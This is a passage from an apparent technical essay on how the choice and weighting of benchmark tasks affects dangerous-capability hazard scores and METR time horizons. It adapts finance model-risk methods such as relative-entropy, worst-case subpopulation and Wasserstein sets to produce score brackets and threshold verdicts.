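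The answers become trivial at larger radii. Once *k* reaches −ln 0.2, or 1.61, the ball contains a mix made up only of completed tasks, and the worst case is 100%. The best case reaches 0% at a much smaller radius, −ln 0.8, or 0.22, because the benchmark contains four times as many failures as successes. The theory doesn't determine the radius, which Breuer and Csiszár say "has to be chosen by hand". A radius of 0.105 is also harder to defend to a regulator than "no group more than doubles", because few people have an intuition for units of relative entropy.

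The same ball gives a bracket of 13% to 28% when applied to the four groups instead of single tasks. This is close to the linear programme's bracket, and the worst-case mix gives each group a weight of about a quarter. So for this benchmark, at least, the choice between groups and single tasks affects the bracket much more than the choice between fixed limits and relative entropy as the measure of change.

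The measure of change must be chosen more carefully in finance than for hazard scores. *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures* (Jin, Laeven and colleagues, 2024) shows that a relative-entropy ball around some common fat-tailed models gives an infinite worst case for expected shortfall, however small the radius. The worst case for a hazard score is always finite because the score can't exceed 100%.

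### Chance successes are not a kind of task

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing any task, whatever the task is about. Changing the mix of tasks can't change its expected score, so the worst and best case should both be 20%. But a test of 100 tasks will produce about 20 successes, and reweighting individual tasks will turn that result into a range of 10% to 40%.

The same thing happens inside the groups. The model completed 2 of the 40 tasks in group A. If all 40 are about equally hard for it, these two successes were luck, and a second run might produce two successes on other tasks. A worst case that doubles the weight of these two tasks assumes more tasks on which the model gets lucky, which no one could plan for. The group method avoids this by giving all 40 tasks the group's success rate of 5%.

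Reweighting individual tasks can reproduce ordinary sampling error. With a radius of 0.019, which is half of 1.96² divided by the number of tasks, the relative-entropy ball gives a range of about 12.6% to 28.2%. This is almost the same as the textbook 95% interval of 12% to 28%, so reporting both would count the same uncertainty twice.

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) checked the effect of weighting all questions equally by drawing 100,000 random sets of weights for each of four benchmarks. They found that a model's score could change by up to 10% on three of them. But they weighted each question independently of its subject, a procedure that statisticians call the Bayesian bootstrap and use to estimate sampling error. With 1,000 to 1,200 questions, it would produce swings of about this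 size even if the model were equally good at every kind of question. Ailem and colleagues also tried weights based on clusters of similar questions, which come closer to testing how the mix of question types affects the score.

Picking the worst and best result for each question after seeing the answers can widen a range much further. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reworded benchmark questions and measured the share each model answered correctly under every wording and the share it answered correctly under at least one. The two shares differed by an average of 74.7 percentage points across 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of that gap is real sensitivity to wording, but chance can also produce a large gap. A model with a 90% chance of answering correctly each time, regardless of wording, would get all of ten versions right for only 35% of questions and at least one right for almost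 all of them.

Task-level results are still useful. Repeated runs can reveal real differences between tasks. If a model completes the same 20 tasks on every run and always fails the other 80, a mix with more tasks like those 20 is worth considering. With only one attempt per task, the evaluator can't tell an easy task from a lucky attempt, and needs other information about what the tasks have in common.

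### Worst-case subpopulations

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a method that falls between reweighting a few fixed groups and reweighting single outcomes. It reweights tasks based on the result expected from their features, *Z*. For a hacking test, the features might be the type of software, the number of steps and the time a skilled person needs. The expected result, μ(*Z*), is the average success rate on tasks with those features. Two tasks with the same features get the same weight, even if the model happened to complete one and fail the other.

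The evaluator also chooses a minimum size α for the subpopulation. The worst case is the highest expected score on any part of the benchmark that contains at least a share α of it:

*W*<sub>α</sub> = max E<sub>*Q*</sub>[μ(*Z*)], over all *Q* with *P* = *aQ* + (1 − *a*)*Q*′ and *a* ≥ α.

Here *P* is the benchmark's mix, *Q* is the subpopulation and *Q*′ is the remainder. The condition means that no kind of task can have more than 1/α times as much weight in *Q* as in *P*. The solution is to sort the tasks by expected success and average the top share α. This is the formula for expected shortfall, with tasks in place of trading days.

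If the group is the only feature in the running example, the worst half of the benchmark is all of D, all of C and 20 tasks from B. The expected number of successes is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 out of 50, so the worst case is 32%. The best half is all of A and 10 tasks from B, which gives a best case of 8%.

The worst case is now above the threshold, although no group's share has more than doubled. This is because a subpopulation can leave tasks out completely, whereas the linear programme kept every group at half its share or more. The linear programme's 29% is the average of the ordinary score, 20%, and the score on the worst third of the benchmark, 38%. Li and colleagues allow for such blends, so an evaluator can choose how far to move from the average towards the worst subpopulation.

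Whether leaving tasks out is reasonable depends on the application. Breuer and Csiszár reject the set of distributions behind expected shortfall because some of them are so far from the estimated model that ordinary estimation or specification errors would be unlikely to produce them. This objection is good for a bank with twenty years of prices, but it seems weaker for a dangerous-capability test, since an attacker may have no use for whole categories of tasks in the benchmark.

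An evaluator who can't settle on α can ask how small the subpopulation can be before its worst case exceeds the acceptable level. Li and colleagues call this size α* a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better. Jeong and Namkoong used the same idea earlier in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020), to find the smallest subpopulation size at which an average finding from a medical or social experiment still holds. In the running example, α* is 60%. The 60 tasks outside group A have an expected score of exactly 30%, the acceptable level, and a smaller selection can score higher. This is a poor certificate, because having too many group A tasks in the benchmark is enough to make the result look safe.

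With many features, nobody knows μ(*Z*) in advance. Li and colleagues estimate it in stages:

1. Split the tasks into several parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other parts, fit a statistical model that predicts success from the features.
3. Use it to predict success on the part set aside, and average the highest predictions, up to a share α.
4. Correct this average by the gap between predicted and actual results on the selected tasks.
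5. Repeat with each part set aside in turn, and average the answers.

The split keeps a lucky success on a task from raising the prediction for that same task. The correction lets the estimate approach the true value at the usual rate for a sample average, even when the fitted model converges more slowly, and it also provides a confidence interval. If the features include the outcome itself, the method reduces to reweighting single tasks, which Li and colleagues describe as the most conservative choice.

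They tested the method on classifiers of satellite images, using pictures from before 2013 to choose among four models with accuracies of about 60%. By average loss, a standard measure of prediction error, the best was a model called DenseNet IRM. By average loss on the worst-case subpopulation, defined by features such as location, year and cloud cover, the best was a model built on CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. On pictures from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had an accuracy of 56%, and the other three had between 51% and 53%, with DenseNet IRM the lowest. On pictures from Africa, where all four did worst, the CLIP model had 38% and the others had between 31% and 33%. This is encouraging evidence that the worst case can predict something the average misses, though it comes from one dataset and four models.

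The image test used about 11,500 pictures, and another test in the paper used records of 4,788 patients, but many dangerous-capability benchmarks have a hundred tasks or fewer. The method's possible error also grows in proportion to 1/α, so results from such small benchmarks can probably be broken down into only a handful of groups.

The evaluator must then choose the groups. Uzunoğlu and colleagues group questions on which the tested model's predicted answers follow similar patterns, arguing that categories made by people may be missing, incomplete or too coarse. For a hazard score, it seems safer to define the groups before the test from the content of the tasks. Groups based on the model's behaviour could partly sort tasks by outcome, so differences between groups would again partly reflect chance. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried groups based only on the text of the questions and found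 a similar overall pattern across benchmarks.

### Sampling error in the worst case

Grouping reduces the influence of chance, but the group rates are still estimates. The model completed 6 of the 10 tasks in group D, which gives a Wilson interval of about 31% to 83%. If the true rate is 83%, the worst case of the linear programme rises from 29% to 33.6%, which puts the model over the threshold.

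The Wilson interval is a good choice for groups of this size. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests whose true success rate they knew. Textbook intervals based on the normal curve were usually too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian method. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the 95% Wilson interval for 15 yes-or-no results contained the true value 95.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed results.

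All of these intervals assume that the results are independent. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, many trials shared the same prompt and game. Accounting for this made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals.

For the score as a whole, the errors of the groups combine. With independent tasks, the standard error of the score under a mix *v* is

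√(Σ *v<sub>g</sub>*² *s<sub>g</sub>*(1 − *s<sub>g</sub>*)/*n<sub>g</sub>*),

where *n<sub>g</sub>* is the number of tasks in the group. For the worst-case mix this is 5.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the benchmark's own mix by the same formula. The worst case is less certain because it puts 60% of the weight on groups C and D, which have only 30 tasks between them. A rough 95% interval around 29% runs from 18% to 40%. The Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives about even odds that the true score under this mix is above 30%.

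Adding tasks would narrow this interval, but not the task bracket, which stays at 10% to 40% however long the test is. Because the margin is only one point, the benchmark would need more than 11,000 tasks in the same proportions to bring the upper end of the interval below 30%. Adding tasks only to groups C and D, which account for about 90% of the variance, would be more efficient.

The calculated worst case is on average a little too high, because the evaluator chooses the worst-case mix after seeing the results and so tends to favour groups in which the model scored high by chance. This bias grows as the groups become more numerous and smaller. Li and colleagues fit on some tasks and average over others to limit it.

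### From bracket to decision

A bracket leads to one of three verdicts:

- If the worst case is below the threshold, the model is below it.
- If the best case is at or above the threshold, the model is above it.
- Otherwise, the test leaves the question undecided.

For the running example, the verdict depends on the tolerance set:

| What is reweighted, and how far | Best case | Worst case | AM | RM | Verdict at 30% |
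|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, half to double | 12.5% | 29% | 0.45 | 0.55 | Below |
| Groups, relative entropy up to 0.105 | 13% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.55 | Below |
| Groups, any half of the benchmark | 8% | 32% | 0.60 | 0.50 | Undecided |
| Single tasks, half to double | 10% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.67 | Undecided |
| Single tasks, relative entropy up to 0.105 | 4% | 40% | 1.00 | 0.56 | Undecided |

RM does not indicate the verdict. It is lowest for a set that leaves the verdict undecided, and it is nearly the same for the two relative-entropy balls, even though the worst case is 28% for one and 40% for the other.

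A stricter version of the rule accounts for sampling error by comparing the threshold with the upper confidence limit of the worst case and the lower confidence limit of the best case. Under this version, the two verdicts of "below" also become "undecided".

Safety engineers use a similar rule. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) asked whether systems that detect cars from laser scans and meet a limit on false detections in one set of conditions still meet it in another, such as rain. They count the limit as applicable if the upper end of a confidence interval is within it, as not applicable if the lower end exceeds it, and as not determined otherwise. They collect results under the new conditions, unlike an evaluator who only reweights existing results.

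Their results show that the three-way rule can often end in "undecided". When they treated every scan as independent, they found that some limits were not met in rain and at long distances. But scans from the same drive resemble each other. When they counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two datasets was large enough to show whether any limit was met. A regulator who adopts the rule therefore has to say in advance what follows from "undecided", or developers will have little reason to run longer tests.

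A reported score of zero needs separate treatment because, if the model fails every task, any reweighting also gives zero. AM and RM are then both zero divided by zero, so neither is defined, and the rule returns "below" for every threshold. Yet by Wilson's formula, 0 successes in 100 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7%, and 0 successes in the 10 tasks of group D are compatible with a rate of up to 28%. If group D had 20% of the weight, it alone could add more than 5 percentage points to the score. For very low scores, the evaluator should report these upper limits in percentage points, because a ratio with a denominator near zero is unstable even when it is defined.

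## Which alternative test distributions count as plausible?

A bracket means little without knowing which distributions are in the tolerance set. Suppose the evaluator in the running example allows every distribution over the 100 tasks. The bracket then runs from 0% to 100%, because a distribution can put all its weight on a task the model failed or on one it completed. For a score *S*, AM is then 1/*S* − 1, here 4, and RM is 1 − *S*, here 0.8, so neither adds information beyond the score. If the evaluator instead allows every mix of the four groups, the bracket runs from 5% to 60%, which are just the success rates of groups A and D.

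Sets built around a reference distribution, if large enough, include every distribution that puts all its weight on a single scenario. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes this for one common kind of set, which at a radius of zero contains only the distribution of the observed data. An evaluator has to choose a size between these extremes and give a reason for it.

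### What could play the part of market prices?

In finance, Cont accepts only models that reproduce the market prices of traded options. Cont also thinks it is easier to choose candidate models for options than for macroeconomics, because traders have settled on a set of standard pricing models for each type of asset. Testers of dangerous capabilities have no market prices to match and no agreed set of standard models. The nearest substitute would be facts about real misuse that every test distribution in the set has to match.

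Medicine comes closer to having such facts. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) compares the questions in health benchmarks with statistics on visits to doctors' offices. People over 65 visit most often, at 550 visits per 100 people, but account for only 4.6% of the benchmark questions. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, but malaria appears in 39 questions and tuberculosis in 25, while COVID-19 appears in 365. An evaluator could use these statistics to reject a mix of questions. But weights based on visits would differ from weights based on deaths, and neither determines how much a rare but serious request should count, such as one from a suicidal user.

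For dangerous capabilities, there seem to be four candidates, all weaker than this.

**Usage records** show what people ask of a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports distances between two public safety benchmarks and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the ordinary conversations (0.014 to 0.020), so they don't provide a common target distribution. These distances don't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, since a test can differ from ordinary use and still closely resemble an attacker's requests. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attack traffic. According to the paper, none exists, and building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks. Developers have private logs, but these only show what users tried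 with existing models and safeguards, and attackers have reason to disguise their requests.

**Incident reports** show which methods attackers use. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Google researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security firm Mandiant. They used these to assemble a "basket" of representative attack chains, which are sequences of stages from first scouting to final damage. Such data can't cover attacks that nobody noticed, or that nobody tried because earlier models were too weak to help.

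**Expert threat models** can include attacks that haven't happened yet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine such models. Each splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attacker techniques, and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm. The estimates come from simulated experts based on language models and from a Delphi study, in which human experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The models help establish which steps matter, but they are less useful for setting the weights, because the experts start from a model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which already depend on someone's choice of tasks.

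Studies of human attackers, in which people attempt the tasks with or without AI, can show how long a task takes a skilled person and where a novice gets stuck. But the organisers usually assign the tasks, so the results give little evidence about which tasks a real attacker would choose.

An evaluator can still use partial facts. Suppose incident reports suggest that groups C and D together make up at most 40% of what attackers attempt. This adds one constraint to the linear programme in which each group's share could halve or double. The worst-case mix previously gave C and D 60% of the weight. It now gives 20% to A, 40% to B and 20% each to C and D, which lowers the worst case from 29% to 27%. The best case stays at 12.5%. More facts would narrow the bracket further, as additional traded options do in Cont's work. These facts would be less reliable than prices, though, because a trader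 who relies on a wrong price tends to lose money, while a wrong guess about attackers may go uncorrected for years.

### The attacker chooses the tasks

Feng and Schlögl (2018), in *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance*, motivate their measure of model risk with a "fictitious adversary" who picks the distribution that hurts the bank most. In most of finance, this adversary is only a way of thinking about the worst case, because share prices aren't set by someone trying to ruin the bank. People who misuse an AI model are real adversaries, and they choose which tasks to give it.

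The relevant distribution therefore depends partly on what people decide, and it can change in response to the test. If a developer blocks requests that resemble group D, attackers will try group C. Even carefully collected records from before the block would then give group D too much weight.

A real attacker also differs from the imaginary one in the linear programme, who only wants the model to succeed as often as possible. Someone after money may prefer a task with a 20% chance of success and a large payoff to one with a 60% chance and a small payoff. It also matters how the tasks fit together:

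- If the four groups are alternative routes to the same harm, an attacker who knows the model's strengths will use group D every time, and the relevant success rate is 60%.
- If an attack needs one task from each group and the results are independent, the chance of completing all four on the first try is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.60, or about 0.2%.
- If the attacker can do the group A step without help, the chance rises to 3.6%.

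Every mix of the groups gives a score between 5% and 60%, so no tolerance set, however wide, contains the second or third answer. An evaluator has to decide whether the tasks are alternative routes or steps before deciding how to weight them. If they are alternative routes, even the bracket that allows every mix is somewhat informative, because its upper end is the score a well-informed attacker would get.

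For steps, the Google framework identifies bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest, and assesses whether AI could make them easier. In the example, the bottleneck is group A, which contributes least to the hazard score. If a new model raised the success rate on group A from 5% to 20%, the score would rise only from 20% to 26%, but the chance of completing the whole attack would quadruple.

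### Tasks the benchmark leaves out

So far, every alternative has reweighted tasks already in the benchmark. The tasks to which a distribution gives any weight are its support, and every distribution in a relative-entropy set puts all its weight within the support of the reference distribution. Relative entropy contains the term ln(*v<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>i</sub>*), which is infinite if a task has some weight in the new mix and none in the old, so no finite radius, however large, admits such a mix.

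Breuer and Csiszár raise this objection to their own method. If a bank assumes that losses can take any value in a continuous range, but the true process produces only certain fixed amounts, the relative entropy between the two distributions is infinite. They don't consider this a serious obstacle in practice, because the worst case hardly changes when one adds distributions that give similar expected values to those already in the set. This reply works for a fine grid that approximates a smooth curve. It doesn't seem to work for a hacking benchmark with no cloud systems in it, because the model's success rate on cloud systems may not be close to its rate on anything in the test.

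Cont similarly criticizes earlier work on model uncertainty, which assumed that all models allow the same possible outcomes and differ only in their probabilities. Under some reference models, this assumption removes all uncertainty about option prices. The equivalent case in AI testing is a hazard score of zero. Reweighting can't change that score, so the evaluator would report no uncertainty about tasks that nobody has tried.

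The choice of measure therefore matters as well as the radius. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows this for extreme losses. Around some reference models, relative entropy admits too many fat-tailed alternatives, while another common measure excludes every model with much fatter tails, however large the radius. Untested tasks raise the same difficulty, because if a measure excludes them at one radius, it excludes them at every radius.

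Benchmarks can leave large gaps in coverage. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps benchmarks for AI agents onto a taxonomy of human work. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of 175 office tasks, covers 30.4% of the work domains and 56.1% of the skills. GDPval has the best coverage even though it is relatively small, so good coverage doesn't require the most tasks. The paper studies ordinary jobs, but an evaluator could map a hacking benchmark onto the MITRE catalogue in the same way.

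### A reserve for untested tasks

The simplest repair sets aside part of the weight for tasks outside the benchmark and assumes nothing about the model's success on them. If the reserve is at most a share *r*, and the worst and best cases on the tested tasks are *W* and *B*, the new bracket is

(1 − *r*)*B* to (1 − *r*)*W* + *r*.

The lower end assumes the model fails every untested task, and the upper end assumes it completes them all. In the running example, a reserve of 10% widens the group bracket from 12.5%–29% to about 11%–36%. This moves the worst case from one point below the 30% threshold to six points above it. A reserve of only 1.4% would be enough to reach the threshold.

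The idea comes from robust statistics, where Peter Huber's contamination model treats a small share of the data as coming from an unknown source. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, relate this model to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Moving 10% of the weight to untested tasks changes no probability by more than 10 percentage points. But a total variation set with that 10% radius is larger than the contamination set, because it can take the weight from whichever group changes the score most. Without any reweighting of groups, contamination gives a bracket of 18% to 28%. The total variation set gives 14% to 29.5%, because it takes the 10 points from group A in the worst case and from group D in the best.

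Relative entropy can also allow a reserve if the evaluator swaps the two distributions and computes Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* ln(*w<sub>i</sub>*/*v<sub>i</sub>*). As Kuhn and colleagues explain, this version stays finite when the new mix includes tasks the old one lacked, as long as every old task keeps some weight. A 10% reserve then has a distance of −ln 0.9, which rounds to 0.105, the radius used earlier for the relative-entropy brackets. At that radius, the swapped version allows untested tasks a tenth of the weight, while the original version allows them none.

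If the model fails every tested task, a 10% reserve gives a range of 0% to 10% instead of just zero. This range is cruder than the intervals for sampling error, but it concerns a different gap in the evidence, one that remains even after a long test with no successes.

Assuming that the model might complete every untested task is harsh. An evaluator might argue that untested tasks are no easier than group D, where the model succeeds 60% of the time. The worst case then falls to about 32%, still above the 30% threshold. To stay below the threshold with a 10% reserve, the evaluator would have to show that the model succeeds on fewer than 39% of untested tasks, most simply by testing some of them.

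The size of the reserve is harder to defend than the formula. If a benchmark covers 30% of the domains in a taxonomy, the other 70% may warrant less than 70% of the weight, because many of them may be irrelevant to any serious attack. But with coverage that low, a reserve of 10% would also need justification.

### Wasserstein sets

A reserve treats all untested tasks alike, but an evaluator may know more, for example that an untested task closely resembles twenty tasks the model failed. The Wasserstein distance uses such knowledge. It is the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each movement is the amount of weight moved times the distance between the two tasks. Moving half the weight by one unit counts the same as moving a tenth of it by five. Weight can also move to tasks outside the benchmark.

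Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, turn the worst case into a search for a single number λ. With *c*(*i*, *y*) for the distance from a tested task *i* to any task *y*, and ε for the radius, the worst case is the smallest value, over all λ ≥ 0, of

λε + Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* max<sub>*y*</sub> [*s*(*y*) − λ*c*(*i*, *y*)].

λ acts as a penalty on distance. Each tested task moves to the task *y* where the success rate, minus λ for each unit of distance, is highest. Weight moves far when λ is small and stays where it is when λ is large.

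In finance, the bank's loss takes the place of *s*(*y*), and the bank can calculate it for any scenario. An evaluator doesn't know the success rate on a task that the model hasn't tried. If that rate could be anything, the model might always succeed on a task arbitrarily close to each one it failed, and the worst case would be 100% at any radius above zero. The method therefore needs a limit *L* on how much the success rate can change per unit of distance. Kuhn and colleagues derive the standard result that the score then can't move by more than *L*ε, so the bracket extends at most from *S* − *L*ε to *S* + *L*ε.

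Suppose the distance between two tasks is the number of doublings in length from the shorter to the longer, with length measured in hours of skilled human work. If the success rate changes by at most 15 percentage points per doubling and the radius is half a doubling, the example's bracket is 12.5% to 27.5%. If the limit is 20 points per doubling, the worst case reaches the threshold. For a model that failed every task, the 15-point limit gives a bracket of 0% to 7.5%.

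*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) also places tasks on a scale of difficulty and proposes two checks. The first is the Wasserstein distance between the benchmark and a target distribution. The second is the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties in the benchmark, since a model can improve within such a gap while its score barely changes. The second check is easier to apply to a dangerous-capability test because it needs no target distribution.

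However, a difficulty scale leaves out a lot. Finding a software flaw and growing a virus might both take an expert eight hours, yet success at one is little evidence about the other. Even within hacking, GPT-6 Astra reportedly did much worse on the version of ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities than on the original. If that gap is real, a distance that ignores the age of a vulnerability would wrongly place the two sets of tasks close together.

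The distance can reflect opinions about which changes are likely. Blanchet and Murthy suggest counting a shift of weight in one direction as larger than the same shift in another, if the modeller trusts one part of the model more. An evaluator who expects attackers to look for easier tasks could count shifts towards short tasks as small. But *L* would still be partly a guess, because an evaluator would estimate it from tested tasks, and the estimate may be wrong for tasks unlike any in the test, which is where it matters.

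### Adding and dropping assumptions

Every tolerance set rests on several assumptions, and one method from insurance measures how much each contributes. It first computes the bracket using only the assumptions that everybody trusts, then adds the others one at a time and records the share of the bracket's width that each removes. In the table below, the first row assumes only that the measured group rates are right and that untested tasks have at most 10% of the weight. The limits on groups apply to the tested part of the mix.

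| Assumption added | Best case | Worst case | Width removed | Verdict at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 64% | | Undecided |
| Each group has half to double its share | 11.3% | 36.1% | 58% | Undecided |
| C and D together have at most 40% | 11.3% | 34.3% | 7% | Undecided |
| Untested tasks have no weight | 12.5% | 27% | 37% | Below |

The limits on each group remove most of the range's width, but the verdict changes only when the evaluator excludes untested tasks. A developer who reported only the last row would rely on an assumption the benchmark gives no evidence for.

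The percentages depend on the order in which the evaluator applies the assumptions. Excluding untested tasks removes only 8% of the width if done first, compared with 37% if done last. To avoid this dependence, the evaluator can start from the full list and drop one assumption at a time. Without the limit on C and D, the worst case is 29% and the verdict stands. The worst case is 36% without the half-to-double limits and 34.3% without the exclusion of untested tasks, so the verdict depends on both of these assumptions.

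The method can also give an assumption partial weight. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure of the half-to-double limits, 80% sure of the limit on C and D if the first assumption holds, and 50% sure that untested tasks don't matter if the first two hold. The four worst cases then get weights of 10%, 18%, 36% and 36%, and their weighted average is about 35%. This is less arbitrary than either treating a doubtful assumption as certain or ignoring it. But an average of worst cases is not a bound, and calculating it requires the kind of probabilities that worst-case methods were meant to avoid.

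### Justifying the radius

Statisticians often base the radius on the amount of data. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compares sets whose radius is just large enough to include the true distribution with a probability above 95%. The radius can shrink as the sample grows. According to the survey by Kuhn and colleagues, the set adds almost nothing to ordinary sampling error if the radius shrinks faster than 1/√*n*, while the shape of the set dominates the result if the radius shrinks more slowly.

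This approach assumes that the data are a sample from the distribution that matters. A benchmark is a sample from whatever distribution its designers had in mind, so a longer test would only shrink the set of plausible distributions around a mix of test items that may be wrong.

A more relevant minimum is that the set should include the mixes competent people already use. If another institute gives the four groups equal weight, group D's share rises from 10% to 25%, so the evaluator needs a factor of 2.5 instead of 2. The group bracket is then 11% to about 32%, and the verdict changes from "below" to "undecided". This rule at least relies on something outside the evaluator's own judgement, although benchmarks that copy one another would make the set look safer than it is.

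Blanchet and Murthy propose inferring the radius from past decisions. If a regulator and an insurance company have repeatedly negotiated how much capital the company must hold, one can calculate the radius that would have made each agreed amount necessary and choose a suitable quantile of these radii. In the running example, a regulator who had demanded more safeguards because of doubts about the task mix would have treated the break-even factor of about 2.14, or a larger one, as plausible. Accepting the score would have implied a smaller factor.

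There are few such decisions to learn from in AI, and the reasons for them are often mixed. Capital negotiations reflect bargaining power as well as evidence, so a radius inferred from a lenient regulator's record would be small even if the real uncertainty were large.

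## How much do published AI scores move when the tasks change?

An evaluator choosing the size of a tolerance set can look at how far real scores have moved when the tasks changed. The best-documented example is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, publishes for leading AI models. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizon isn't a hazard score, but according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tends to prioritize models whose results will inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, so a longer horizon counts as worse here.

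### How METR calculates a time horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its estimates depend on its own choices. At that point it had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a human about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, typically eight, and METR fits a curve to the results:

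*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *p* is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four single-task families. This weighting is a choice of evaluation distribution, but weighting all tasks equally would change the horizons by less than 10%.

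Unlike a hazard score, a time horizon can fall when the model does better. METR took the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and replaced its few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallow, and without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. An evaluator therefore can't find the worst case by moving weight towards completed tasks, as they can for a hazard score, and has to refit the curve for every mix of tasks.

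### Twelve hours or five?

METR's published time horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, it was 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaving them out is a reasonable precaution because a model may have seen them in training, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research problems. On four of them, the earlier Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. METR thinks these gains are real because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere. But a handful of the 230 tasks accounts for most of a difference of almost five hours. For most other models, the horizon measured on the private tasks was within 5% to 10% of the published one.

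Other reasonable curves gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. One of them, which uses the same slope for every model, predicted results on left-out task families better than METR's published method. METR also tried to correct for errors in the human times. These errors are large, with about 80% of single timed attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. METR added more and more artificial noise to the times, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to no noise. It couldn't rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

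| Tasks | Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All | As published | 11 h 59 min |
| All | Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| All | Corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private only | As published | 7 h 11 min |
| Private only | Corrected for noisy human times | 5 h 20 min |
| Private only | Corrected, with at least a 0.5% chance of failure on any task | 5 h 9 min |

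If these six figures form the tolerance set, METR published the worst case, which is the most cautious figure, so AM and RM are both 0. The highest figure is 2.3 times the lowest, close to the average ratio of 2.26 that Danielsson and colleagues found among banks' VaR forecasts. With an invented threshold of 8 hours, the verdict would be "undecided".

However, the RM of 0 depends on which alternatives METR tried. When a human tester fails a task, METR leaves the attempt out of the average time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the upper figure applied to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be about 17 hours 37 minutes. Adding this one alternative to the table raises AM to 0.47 and RM to 0.45.

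METR says the choice of tasks often changes the time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. On a linear scale, a range from half the published horizon to double it gives an AM of 1 and an RM of 0.67. On a logarithmic scale, the published horizon is exactly in the middle of that range, so RM is 0.5. An evaluator who reports RM for a time horizon therefore has to say which scale they used.

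### What METR's confidence interval covers

METR regards the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty in its results, and says that its confidence intervals already include it. It calculates them with a bootstrap, which works by resampling the existing data:

1. Draw task families at random from the suite, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as before.
2. Within each family drawn, do the same with its tasks, and within each task with the model's attempts.
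3. Fit the curve to this new set of results and record the horizon.
4. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

With 80 families, a typical draw leaves out more than a third and includes others two or three times. The interval therefore gives a fair idea of how much the horizon might change if METR wrote another 230 tasks in the same way. But no draw can include a kind of task the suite lacks, and on average every family keeps its present weight. The interval has the same limitation as relative-entropy sets, which can't give weight to anything outside the benchmark.

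Other kinds of task can have very different horizons. A note on the method's limits, by one of the METR researchers who developed it, reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. Opus 4.5 had a published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at the time, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the same ratio applied, its horizon for visual computer use would be three to seven minutes.

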